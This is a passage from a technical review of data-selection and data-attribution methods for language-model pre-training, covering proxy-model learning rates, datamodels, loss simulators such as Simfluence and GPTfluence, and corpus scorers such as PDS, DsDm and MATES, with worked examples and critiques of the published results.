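### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

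Developers usually train every proxy with the same settings so that the comparison is fair. The team that trains the target model then tunes the settings to the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the best dataset should therefore be the one that does best after its own tuning:

best dataset = the Dᵢ with the lowest value of min over λ of L(θ(Dᵢ; λ))

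where λ stands for the training settings, θ(Dᵢ; λ) is the model that results from training on dataset Dᵢ with those settings, and L is the validation loss.

The researchers used 23 datasets, which they call data recipes. Ten were mixtures of the Pile's sources, three were established web corpora, six combined text of higher and lower estimated quality, and four were filtered to remove repetitive documents, with varying strictness. The proxies had 70 or 125 million weights, and the main targets had 774 million and 1 billion. They tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

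When proxies were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking for the tuned target, GPT2-Large, which has 774 million weights. Small changes in the learning rate could reverse a comparison. At one ordinary rate, a 125-million-weight GPT-2 did better when trained on the web corpus DCLM than on a version with stricter filtering of repetitive text. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results on both validation loss and benchmarks. Choosing the top few recipes with a standard proxy could leave the target's validation loss more than 0.25 nats higher than with the best recipe.

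Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend training the proxy with a tiny learning rate. For the 125-million-weight GPT-2 and a tuned Pythia-1B, this raised the rank correlation to more than 0.95. The main text gives the learning rate for that result as 10⁻⁵, but the caption of the matching plot gives 10⁻⁶; the standard rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The discrepancy probably matters little, because both rates are in the range they recommend. In tests against GPT2-Large, all three kinds of proxy reached correlations above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴.

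### Why a tiny rate might help

The argument uses the same one-step approximation as TracIn, but keeps the curvature term. If a is the alignment between a dataset's gradient and the validation gradient, and b measures the curvature along the dataset's gradient, the validation loss falls by approximately

ηa − ½η²b

When η is small, the first term determines which dataset looks better, but at a larger η the curvature term can reverse that order. For example, dataset A might have a = 1 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 6.

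| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0087 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Best rate for each | 0.050 | 0.0675 |

The order flips at a rate of 0.05. This explains why rankings are stable when every rate is tiny, but not why they should match the ranking after tuning. In this example, A ranks higher at a tiny rate and B ranks higher after tuning. They can differ because the largest possible fall is a²/(2b), which depends on curvature as well as alignment. The claim that results at a tiny rate predict a dataset's tuned performance therefore depends on the experiments, where the two agreed closely across the 23 recipes.

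Wang, Wu and colleagues checked the role of gradient alignment by summing the dot product of the training and validation gradients over 2,000 steps. Apart from the learning rate, this is the TracIn score summed over every example the run used. Across recipes, the totals for the small and large GPT-2 models had a correlation above 0.98 at small learning rates and above 0.8 at standard ones. The proxy's total also predicted the tuned target's loss with a correlation of about 0.88, even at high rates, where the correlation for the proxy's own loss was below 0.4. This is encouraging for first-order scores, although each total covers a whole dataset rather than a single example.

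The paper also proves a theorem for a much simpler system, the random-feature model. This is a two-layer network in which the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the second layer learns. If the network is wide enough, training lasts long enough and the learning rate is small enough, two datasets rank in the same order as they would by the lowest loss each can achieve at infinite width.

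The theorem's setting differs from language-model training in several ways. Features never change, a limitation it shares with the kernel theory of the previous section. Each input has exactly one correct output, whereas many words can follow the same text. Every dataset also covers the whole range of possible inputs, so in the long run two datasets can differ only in their outputs, but real recipes differ mainly in which texts they contain.

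The proof also requires a minimum learning rate, and this minimum falls as the number of steps rises. The proof works by showing that training brings the network close to its best achievable loss. A language model trained at the recommended learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is still far from that loss when training ends, so the theorem describes slow training that gets much closer to completion than the recommended practice does.

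It is an open question whether a tiny learning rate would help with single documents. When two datasets differ by one document, the differences in alignment and curvature are both tiny, so the learning rate at which their order flips need not be any lower. The remedy could therefore work in principle, but Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it only on whole recipes.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

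In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small experiment leads to the right choice between two datasets. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each, for 1,050 models in all. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results predicted which corpus would give the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion weights. Results from models with 150 million weights predicted this correctly for about 80 per cent of pairs.

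That corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.8, again assuming normal distributions, and a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to about 90 per cent of pairs. The result therefore broadly agrees with what Wang, Wu and colleagues found at standard learning rates, though one study measured benchmark accuracy and the other validation loss. Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every corpus at a given size, and Wang, Wu and colleagues object that the winning corpora may win only with those settings.

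Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of training proxies of several sizes and extrapolating the trend for each corpus, but none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. In principle, extrapolation could identify cases where one corpus overtakes another as models grow, which can't be detected from a single proxy size.

Changing how the small models were scored helped more. On two tests of programming ability, their accuracy was useless for choosing between corpora because the tasks were too hard for them. But the probability they assigned to the correct answer predicted the better corpus about 80 per cent of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics tests.

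Tasks were easier to predict when the corpora produced widely different scores or when scores varied little between seeds. By this standard, the effects of single documents are hard to predict, because they are tiny compared with the variation between seeds.

### Tests with single examples

Three studies from 2026 examine whether scores for individual examples transfer between models, but none of them concerns pre-training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored fine-tuning examples with one model and used the scores to filter the data for another. It tested whether removing the most influential 20 per cent of examples had a different effect from removing the least influential 20 per cent, so it did not measure the effect of removing a single example. Scores from other models had some predictive power, but the target model's own scores generally worked best. Among Qwen models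 of different sizes, scores sometimes transferred better in one direction than in the other, and transfer did not steadily improve or worsen with the size of the source model.

*σTransfer* (2026) used narrow networks to choose which news articles to label for a wider network that sorts them by topic. It relies on µP, a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates to a network's width so that narrow and wide networks train alike. With 5,000 labels to start from, using a network one-sixteenth as wide to choose the articles made the wide network only 0.14 percentage points less accurate than using the wide network itself. This is a good result for transfer, but it only compares the two networks' choices, so it doesn't show that either network ranked a particular article correctly.

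A target model's own influence scores can be a weak standard for judging a proxy's scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning affects how readily a model declines unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they took the 2.5 per cent of examples that influence functions rated most helpful or most harmful for this behaviour, then doubled their weight or deleted them. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, even though the scores were computed on the same model each time. Scores from a proxy would have the same problem, plus any error added by the change of model.

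None of these studies checked a proxy's forecast by removing one pre-training document from a larger model's run.

### Choosing a proxy

No study here gives a rule for how large a proxy should be, and Wang, Wu and colleagues leave the question open. The pre-training experiments that retrained the target model used targets with at most about a billion weights, so applying their results to a commercial model means extrapolating a long way. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* covers a wider range, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Across these models, literary text was more effective at moving the weights towards their final values early in training, and scientific and technical text was more effective later. This pattern is for broad kinds of text, so we can infer little from it about individual documents.

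With little compute, a developer can score the same documents using proxies of two sizes, then repeat the scoring at one of those sizes with a second set of seeds. If scores disagree between seeds, the problem is noise, and averaging over more runs should help. If they agree between seeds but disagree between sizes, the documents' effects depend on model size, and averaging won't remove the disagreement.

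For comparing whole datasets, the recommended learning rate is one or two orders of magnitude below the standard one, or about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models. Much lower rates cause rounding errors, because changes smaller than about 10⁻⁷ are lost when added to a 32-bit number near 1. It is less clear whether this advice suits gradient scores for single documents. At 10⁻⁶, AdamW would normally move each weight of the 125-million-weight proxy by no more than about 0.02 over the whole run, so the proxy may learn too few features to show what a capable model would learn from a document.

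These experiments commonly use three seeds, which is often too few to separate similar datasets. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy between seeds could reach 2 percentage points at 1 billion weights. With that much variation, a developer needs about 16 seeds per corpus to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two corpora. Tiny learning rates also make the rankings vary less between seeds, so the developer needs fewer runs.

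The number of tokens per weight seems to matter less. In a smaller test with 14 recipes and a 410-million-weight target, Wang, Wu and colleagues used tiny learning rates and found correlations above 0.85 at ratios from 20 to 160 tokens per weight. A 70-million-weight proxy reached a correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of its 11,000 steps, so they could also stop training early. Stopping at 1,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising, worked noticeably worse.

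A short run leaves most candidate documents unseen. Khaddaj and colleagues trained three 125-million-parameter models on 1.3 million sequences each, then used them to score 80 million sequences. None of the three models had trained on at least 95 per cent of the sequences scored.

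## Learning to predict outcomes from earlier training runs

A developer who has trained many models on different selections of data can also fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the training examples used. This requires enough records of which examples each run used and how well the resulting model performed, but no gradients. The developer can then predict how a planned run would perform with and without a document, and the difference is an estimate of the document's effect.

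### Regression on random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) developed the simplest version in *Datamodels*. They trained image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset, then used linear regression to predict a classifier's output on one test image from the list of training images in its subset. If wᵢ is 1 when the subset includes example i and 0 when it doesn't, a linear datamodel is

f̂(w) = b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

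The coefficient cᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. Each measured output needs its own regression, but all the regressions can use the same training runs.

Here is an invented case with three documents and four runs:

| Run | Document A | Document B | Document C | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 3.10 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 3.25 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 3.35 |
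| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.00 |

The average loss is 3.05 with A and 3.30 without it, so A's coefficient is −0.25. The same comparison gives −0.10 for B and 0 for C. Comparing averages is enough here because B and C appear equally often in the runs with A and the runs without it. Random subsets are rarely this balanced, but the regression corrects for that. The fitted formula also predicts the loss of runs that nobody has done, such as 3.00 for a run with A and B but not C.

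Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on new random subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained 100 models on each subset and averaged the outputs, which removed most of the noise from the random seed. The predictions matched these averages almost perfectly, even though the formula is linear. The new subsets came from the same distribution as the subsets used for fitting, so the test doesn't show how well the formula predicts the results of training on the full dataset. The LDS grew out of this kind of test.

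That matters for redundant documents. In the earlier case, two examples each halve a loss of 100. If each random subset includes each example with a probability of one half, the average loss is 37.5 with the first example and 75 without it, so its coefficient is −37.5. The second example gets the same coefficient. This is the average of an example's two true effects, which are −50 without the other example and −25 with it.

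Ilyas and colleagues released data that include predictions from four million trained networks. These were small image classifiers, and language models train too slowly to repeat this. Without further assumptions, a regression needs at least as many runs as coefficients. With one coefficient per row, the small GPT-2 run described earlier would require about 2.4 million runs. If each used half the data and took about five hours, one machine would need more than 1,300 years.

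Noise increases the number of runs needed. Suppose the unexplained variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, close to what Speck and Shepard found in their paired runs. Detecting an effect of 0.000003 nats, the effect of one row if all rows contributed equally, would then take about six million runs. Those runs would measure every row at once, so this is still far more efficient than using twin runs, which would need about two million runs to measure a single row that precisely.

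### Assuming that few examples matter

Regression needs far fewer runs if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Laboratories use the same idea when they pool blood samples to find a rare infection. A few dozen well-chosen pools can identify one infected person among thousands by which combination of pools tests positive.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, apply this idea to pre-training. They assign each training example to a few random subsets and measure how each subset affects the loss on a test text. Let y be the list of measured effects, and M a table of zeros and ones that records which subsets contain which examples. The method looks for the coefficients c that minimise

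½‖y − Mc‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term measures how badly the coefficients fit the measurements, and the second penalises nonzero coefficients. If only k of n examples matter and their effects add up, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

They also avoid retraining a model for each subset. They freeze the weights of one finished model and train a small add-on for each subset, called a steering operator, that adjusts the model's output scores. Each operator is trained to improve predictions on its subset's text while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. Another term in the training objective encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

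The measurements in y are therefore simulated. Dagli and colleagues at one point describe the operators as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but their algorithm uses no retrained models. An operator learns to make the subset's text more probable, and the method assumes that this resembles the effect of including the subset in the training data.

Tests on pre-trained models modestly support the assumption. For models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE's average LDS over 500 test texts was between 0.158 and 0.179. The best rival method scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest. A simple comparison of the words in the training and test texts scored between 0.084 and 0.095. STRIDE is an improvement, but the correlation is still weak, even though the models compared were trained on different random 30 per cent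 samples of the data.

In another check, which came closer to testing single examples, Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples for a test text and compared the result with a step on random examples. The average differences in log-probability ranged from −0.0125 to 0.0055 nats per token, and most were close to zero. By their formula, a negative value means that the random examples helped more, although they interpret negative values as success.

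Sparsity is plausible for a single test text, such as a question about a rare fact, but much less so for average loss on a large held-out set, which probably depends slightly on each of millions of documents. The solutions for pre-trained models had only about 55 non-zero coefficients per test text, but the penalty pushes coefficients to zero, so this isn't evidence that the true effects are sparse.

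### Simulating a run step by step

A datamodel ignores the order of the data and predicts only the final result. Simfluence, the simulator that Guu and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts the loss on a test example after every training step. If c_t is the batch used at step t, then

Lₜ = α(cₜ)Lₜ₋₁ + β(cₜ)

Each training example has two learned numbers, a multiplicative term A and an additive term B. The factor α is the sum of the A terms in the batch, and β is the sum of the B terms. If a batch contains only one example, A = 0.5 and B = 0 mean that the example halves the loss.

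With these terms, Simfluence correctly predicts the losses for the redundant pair in either order. A purely additive simulator must give each example one fixed effect. If each comes first in half of the recorded runs, the best fixed effect is −37.5, the same as the datamodel's coefficient.

| Examples used so far | True loss | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
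| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Two | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A third of the same kind | 12.5 | −12.5 | 12.5 |

The additive prediction is wrong after one example and gives an impossible value after three. The multiplicative version correctly shows that a document helps less when the model already predicts the test text well.

However, Simfluence handles redundancy only through the current loss. It doesn't track which documents lowered the loss, so it treats two copies of one document the same as two documents on different aspects of the test text if their A terms match. It also can't represent examples that work only in combination. In an example from Guu and colleagues, a model may need both a document that places Paris in France and another that places France in Europe to learn that Paris is in Europe.

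Fitting the two numbers requires at least two observations of each example. If the loss falls from 100 to 50 when a run uses a document once, the document may have halved the loss or subtracted 50 from it. A second use that starts from a loss of 60 would show which, because the loss would fall to 30 in the first case and 10 in the second. With larger batches, the developer needs at least 2n recorded steps for n examples, because each example has two unknown numbers.

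For the small GPT-2 run, with 256 rows per step, this minimum is 512 complete runs, or about 5,000 hours. That is surprisingly feasible, but it assumes no noise. In the experiments, the fitting runs supplied roughly 5 to 13 steps per example, and matching that would take about 1,300 to 3,300 runs. Even that many would probably be too few, because a single row has a much smaller effect in pre-training.

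Those experiments all concerned fine-tuning. For each combination of task, model and tuning method, Guu and colleagues did 32 runs, using 22 to fit the simulator and 10 to test it. They also compared the simulator with TracIn on two tasks, COPA and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using T0, a 3-billion-weight model, and tuning only a small number of added weights.

| Task | Simfluence: squared error | TracIn: squared error | Simfluence: rank correlation | TracIn: rank correlation |
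| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 1.50 | 5.87 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| RTE | 0.82 | 3.32 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they measure how much better the simulator followed a loss curve than TracIn did. The errors are still large for forecasting a document's effect. A squared error of 0.82 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.9 nats, which is hundreds of thousands of times one row's equal share in the GPT-2 run.

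The correlations measure how well the simulator ranks test examples by final loss, not how well it ranks training examples by effect. The simulator is given each test example's true initial loss, and examples that are hard before fine-tuning are often still hard afterwards. The correlation can therefore be high even if the simulator is wrong about which training examples helped.

### Replacing examples with features

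A new document has no A or B term, so Simfluence can't score it. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, address this with a method called GPTfluence. They use a small pre-trained language model, an encoder, to turn every training and test example into a list of numbers. Two learned matrices, P and Q, then produce the multiplicative term for training example z and test example x:

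A(z, x) = [P e(z)] · [Q e(x)]

where e is the encoder's output. A second pair of matrices produces the additive term. One simulator can now cover many training and test examples, and a developer can apply it to any text that the encoder can read.

Chai and colleagues collected 352 fine-tuning runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The runs were short, with at most 288 steps, and used pools of about 200 examples per task. When the simulators had been trained on other runs containing all the same examples, GPTfluence had an average squared error of 0.015 for a 410-million-weight model fine-tuned on one task at a time, compared with 0.026 for Simfluence. The rank correlations were almost identical, at 0.933 and 0.931. GPTfluence's advantage in squared error was much larger when the models learned several tasks together.

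New examples were harder. These are the results for RTE and for WebNLG, a task that involves turning structured data into sentences:

| Task | New to the simulator | Squared error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | Nothing | 0.036 | 0.75 |
| RTE | Training examples | 0.346 | 0.91 |
| RTE | Training and test examples | 0.984 | −0.05 |
| WebNLG | Nothing | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| WebNLG | Training examples | 1.251 | 0.89 |
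| WebNLG | Training and test examples | 0.886 | 0.19 |

The rows with new training examples are closest to a developer's situation, since the candidate documents are new but the test set can stay the same. In those rows, squared error rose about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG. The correlation stayed high and increased on RTE, which is further reason to doubt that it measures knowledge of the training examples. When the models learned several tasks together, the correlations for new training examples were only −0.08 on RTE and 0.36 on WebNLG.

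Chai and colleagues conclude that GPTfluence generalises to unseen data. It does produce forecasts for such data, but the size of its errors suggests that it learned rather little about why one text helps more than another. A test with wrong labels also suggests this. After the researchers flipped 40 per cent of the labels in a set of film reviews, GPTfluence's ranking was about as useful as a random ordering for finding the wrong ones, although correcting the labels in that order gave better test accuracy.

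### Estimating a different order from one run

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, use one reference run to predict what would happen if the same batches came in another order. Let θₜ be the reference run's weights after t steps, and γₜ the unknown weights after t steps in the new order. Adam's update is a function Γ of the current weights and the batch. If the new order uses batch B at the next step, then

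γₜ₊₁ ≈ γₜ − η[Γ(θₜ, B) + Γ′(θₜ, B)(γₜ − θₜ)]

Γ(θₜ, B) is the update that batch B would have produced in the reference run at that step. The term with the derivative Γ′ corrects for the difference between the two sets of weights. Yang and colleagues calculate both quantities for every pairing of checkpoint and batch, compress them with random projections and store them. They can then estimate the result of any new batch order without training again.

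The method makes several approximations beyond the linear one. It estimates curvature from the change in gradient between neighbouring checkpoints, one weight at a time, so it ignores how weights interact. It also takes Adam's running averages from the reference order, although a new order would change them. Yang and colleagues also present a version with a second-order term, which was more accurate in four of six tests.

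Unlike Simfluence and GPTfluence, this method has been tested on language models trained from scratch. The researchers trained a model with 636 million weights on Wikipedia articles, split into between 8 and 256 batches. For each number of batches, they retrained the model with the batches in ten random orders and compared its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) with the method's estimates. With 256 batches, the average error was 0.021 for the first-order version, 0.037 for the second-order version and 0.047 for random guesses within the range of the true results.

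Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always guessing the midpoint would give a quarter less error if the true results were spread evenly over their range. With 8, 16 and 32 batches, the first-order estimates had 20 to 29 per cent less error than random guesses, so they may have been no better than always guessing the same value. The 56 per cent improvement at 256 batches was more convincing.

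Yang and colleagues also used the estimates to search for a good order. With 256 batches, the best order they found gave a perplexity of 1.318 after actual training, compared with 1.370 for a random order and 1.365 for the best existing rule. The estimated perplexity for that order was 1.346, which understated its improvement over the random order by about half.

All these perplexities seem too low to be right. A perplexity of 1.4 means a loss of about 0.34 nats per token, while the small GPT-2 model ended with a loss near 3.2 after 9,536 steps. A new model is unlikely to get so low in as few as eight updates. The averages may be this low because they include padding or other tokens that are trivial to predict.

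Calculating a gradient for every pair of checkpoint and batch takes T² batch gradients for a run of T steps, as many as T full training runs. This is acceptable for 8 steps and a thousand candidate orders, where the reported speed-up is up to 133 times. The small GPT-2 run would need the equivalent of 9,536 full runs. The method also works with whole batches rather than individual examples, and even with 256 batches, each contains 0.4 per cent of the data.

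### Using these methods for a planned run

| Method | Can it score an example absent from every run? | Can it simulate a longer run or larger model? | What the published records cost | Type of training tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datamodels | No | No | Four million networks in the released data | Image classification |
| STRIDE | Perhaps, after new operators are in place; no test | No test | One finished model, then up to 9.9 hours on one graphics processor | Pre-training up to 1.38 billion weights, and fine-tuning |
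| Simfluence | No | Longer in principle, with the same examples; no test | 32 runs for each combination of task, model and tuning method | Fine-tuning |
| GPTfluence | Yes, with much larger errors | No test of either | 352 runs | Fine-tuning |
| Order estimator | No test | No | One run, plus a gradient for every checkpoint and batch | Pre-training up to 1.4 billion weights, with at most 256 batches |

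STRIDE's entry in the second column is inferred from its algorithm. An operator learns from the subset's text, and the frozen model need not have trained on that text. A developer could therefore freeze a finished proxy, put new candidate documents into the subsets and fit the operators. The scores would describe how the documents relate to what the proxy has already learned, but it is an open question whether they would predict effects in a larger model.

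Longer runs are also hard to simulate because Simfluence and GPTfluence have no input for the learning rate, so an example's A and B terms stay the same whenever a run uses it. That may be tolerable in a short fine-tuning run, but the learning rate and the model's abilities both change greatly during pre-training. Chai and colleagues tested several model sizes, but they fitted each simulator to runs of the same model size it was tested on, so the results don't show that a simulator fitted to small models works for large ones.

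Forecasting the rest of a run is more practical if the developer only wants the overall loss. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives a language model the first 20 per cent of a run's loss curve and a description of its architecture, optimizer and training budget. For one small model, the median forecast had an average error of 0.045, compared with 0.58 when the language model was given only the curve. But the description did not identify the mixture of training data, so changing the documents would not have changed the forecast unless it also changed the early curve.

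## Scoring a whole corpus before the main run

A corpus contains too many documents for a developer to compute a careful first-order estimate for each one. Instead, the developer can compute estimates for a small random sample and use them to train a scorer, a model that predicts a document's value from its text. The developer then runs the scorer over the whole corpus, keeps the documents with the highest scores and starts the main run. The scorer can handle documents that no earlier run has used.

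Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, carry out this plan with a method called PDS. (The name stands for PMP-based data selection, and PMP is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem from control theory.)

### The area under the loss curve

PDS gives each document n a weight γₙ, which stays the same throughout training. The weights cannot be negative, and they add up to 1. If J is the loss on a chosen set of downstream texts, PDS looks for the weights that minimise

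J(θ₁) + J(θ₂) + … + J(θ_T)

This sum approximates the area under the downstream loss curve, so it rewards fast learning as well as a low final loss.

To calculate the scores, the program trains a model with the current weights and then works backwards through the run. It carries a vector λ, which Gu and colleagues call the target vector:

λ_T = ∇J(θ_T), then λₜ = ∇J(θₜ) + (I − ηHₜ)λₜ₊₁

Here Hₜ is again the Hessian of the training loss. A document's score is the dot product of λ with the document's gradient, added up over the run:

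scoreₙ = Σ λₜ₊₁ · gₙ(θₜ)

This is the unrolled first-order estimate applied to a different measurement, the loss summed over all training steps. The backward vector λ therefore differs from the earlier a only by gaining ∇J(θₜ) at every step. Gu and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the derivative of the summed loss with respect to γₙ is −η times the score.

The earlier one-weight example had a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 3 and a document gradient of 2. If the downstream gradient is 0.5 at every step, λ is 0.5 at the end, 0.85 one step earlier and 1.095 one step before that. A document used with two steps still to come lowers the summed loss by about 0.1 × 1.095 × 2 = 0.219, which is the sum of its effect immediately after its own step (0.1) and after each of the two later steps (0.07 and 0.049). Using the document one step later increases its effect on the final loss from 0.049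 to 0.07 but reduces its effect on the sum to 0.17. In PDS, a document's weight applies at every step, so its score adds up contributions from the whole run and doesn't require choosing a particular step.

The area under the loss curve is only a proxy for the final model's loss, which is what matters to a developer. Gu and colleagues justify the proxy with a power law. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C/tᶜ, with c below 1, the area after a long run of T steps is roughly T times the final reducible loss, divided by 1 − c. Because c can vary between datasets, the area and the final loss can rank two datasets differently. A curve with c = 0.5 that ends at 0.10 has an area of 0.20T, while a curve with c = 0.4 that ends at 0.11 has an area of 0.183T, so minimising the area would favour the worse final model. Curves for similar datasets may rarely differ that much.

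Taken literally, the optimality conditions put all the weight on the documents with the highest score, possibly just one. This made training unstable, so PDS raises each document's weight in proportion to its score, then adjusts the weights so that they are non-negative and add up to 1. The resulting scores are only relative, so a developer can't use them to determine a document's effect in nats, or even whether it helps or hurts.

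PDS also scores each document separately. Near-copies have similar gradients and therefore similar scores, so a selection that includes one of them will probably include the others. Gu and colleagues sketch a penalty for similarity but leave it to future work.

### From a small sample to 125 billion tokens

Solving the problem exactly would require training the model repeatedly, updating the example weights each time. PDS updates them once, starting from equal weights, so its scores are first-order estimates for an unweighted corpus.

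Gu and colleagues computed the scores with a proxy model of 160 million weights, which they trained for 50,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 10,000. From each of the five checkpoints, they ran 100 steps of SGD, then worked backwards through those steps to score a sample of 160,000 sequences, or about 0.2 billion tokens. They then averaged the five sets of scores. The horizon is therefore at most 100 steps, although the target runs lasted 100,000.

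They also derived a version for Adam, but it brought no substantial improvement in pilot experiments, unlike Deng and colleagues' correction for AdamW. Perhaps errors in individual scores matter less when selecting a large dataset.

The scorer is a language model with 125 million weights. It averages its final hidden states over a document and converts the average into one number. The researchers fine-tuned it to minimise the squared error between that number and the computed score. They then used it to score a web corpus of 125 billion tokens, from which they kept 50 billion. They added a little random noise to the ranking to make the selection more varied.

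On sequences held out from the scorer's training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the computed scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the scorer puts a random pair of documents in the right order about 68 per cent of the time. Of the documents in its top 40 per cent, about 61 per cent are also in the top 40 per cent by computed score, compared with 40 per cent by chance. The researchers used the same held-out sequences to decide when to stop training the scorer, so the correlation is slightly inflated. The correlation also measures only agreement with the proxy's estimates, which may themselves be wrong.

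The selected data did produce better models. These are average accuracies on nine benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model size | Random selection | PDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| 470 million | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 49.3 | 51.0 |

The benchmarks did not include LIMA, the set of 1,030 instructions and responses used as the downstream text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on selected data matched the ordinary run's accuracy with half the training compute, which is the basis for the claimed twofold speed-up.

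Gu and colleagues estimate that selection takes about a ninth as much compute as that 1.7-billion-weight run. This seems too low. By their rule of two operations per weight per token, the scorer needs about 0.31 × 10²⁰ operations to read 125 billion tokens, five times what they list. With that correction, selection takes nearly a sixth as much compute as the training run, and the speed-up for a single run of this size falls to about 1.5. Selection is more worthwhile if several models, or a much larger one, use the same data.

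The claims about much larger models are extrapolations. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 1.7 billion weights and 50 billion tokens. They then predicted that a model with the size and training budget of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens) would reach a loss of 2.838 nats with PDS and 2.851 without. The claim that PDS reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.8 also depends on a scaling law. They observed that, with only 50 billion tokens available, training four times on the best quarter gave a lower loss than training once on everything.

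The benefit also depended heavily on the choice of J. With ordinary web text as the downstream set, the 160-million-weight model averaged 43.0, slightly below its average with random selection. It reached 43.7 with LAMBADA, whose passages mostly come from stories, and 45.0 with LIMA.

### A gradient for every candidate

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, computed gradients for all 217 million candidate sequences from the web corpus C4 instead of using a scorer. The gradients came from four proxy models with 125 million weights each. They then used TRAK to turn the gradients into linear datamodels, one for each example from the target tasks LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy (trivia questions). Finally, they averaged each candidate's coefficients over the target examples and kept the candidates with the largest predicted reduction in loss.

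A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data averaged 38.3 per cent on 15 benchmarks, compared with 36.3 per cent when trained on random data. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute also averaged 38.3 per cent. The gains from selection were mostly on reading comprehension and general knowledge tasks, which resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 44.9 to 42.3 per cent.

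Computing the gradients directly avoids the scorer's errors, but at six operations per weight per token, the gradients alone take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, over three times as many as training the 1.3-billion-weight model. Engstrom and colleagues reasonably reply that this is little compute next to a commercial run and that a developer can reuse the gradients. Still, the developer must compute a gradient on each proxy for every new document, whereas a scorer only has to read the document.

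### Refitting the scorer during the run

PDS and DsDm fix each document's score in advance. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) argue in *MATES* that this is a mistake, because different documents help a model most at different stages of training. Their method pauses the main run at intervals to test individual documents. For each one, it trains a copy of the current model on that document for a single step and records the change in loss on LAMBADA. It then trains a small BERT-based scorer to predict these changes from the text, and uses the predictions to select data for the next stretch of training.

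In the experiments, the scorer was refitted every 10,000 steps. By step 40,000, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with newly measured effects. For scorers fitted only once, at a checkpoint from step 10,000 or 50,000, the correlation stayed below 0.5. The data they selected also led to noticeably worse accuracy, especially early in training. Part of the difference may come from the refitted scorer's extra training, since each refit continues from the last.

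It isn't clear how much of the change in value reflects what the model has learned. A one-step effect also depends on the exact weights used to measure it, so it may fluctuate within a short stretch of training. In *MATES*, one blog post ranked first among 80,000 documents at step 10,000 and dropped to around 6,400th by step 20,000. The post was still in the top 8 per cent, and the method selects 20 per cent.

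Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent for a model with 410 million parameters, and from 46.4 to 47.5 per cent for one with a billion. If the errors reported for each benchmark are independent, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gains are therefore about two standard errors, without accounting for variation between training seeds.

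MATES makes its predictions during training rather than before it. The target model trains on random data for the first 10,000 steps, and every label after that comes from that model. *DAiSy* (2026) accordingly separates static methods, which score each document once in advance, from online methods, which use signals from the current model.

PDS still makes its forecast before the main run, and it partly accounts for timing by averaging over five stages of the proxy's training. This seems to help, since the 160-million-weight model's accuracy was 45.0 with the average, 44.0 with the checkpoint from step 50,000 alone, and 43.4 with checkpoints from later in the run. But each document still gets one score for the whole target run, so PDS can't identify a document that would help only near the end.

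### Training the scorer with metagradients

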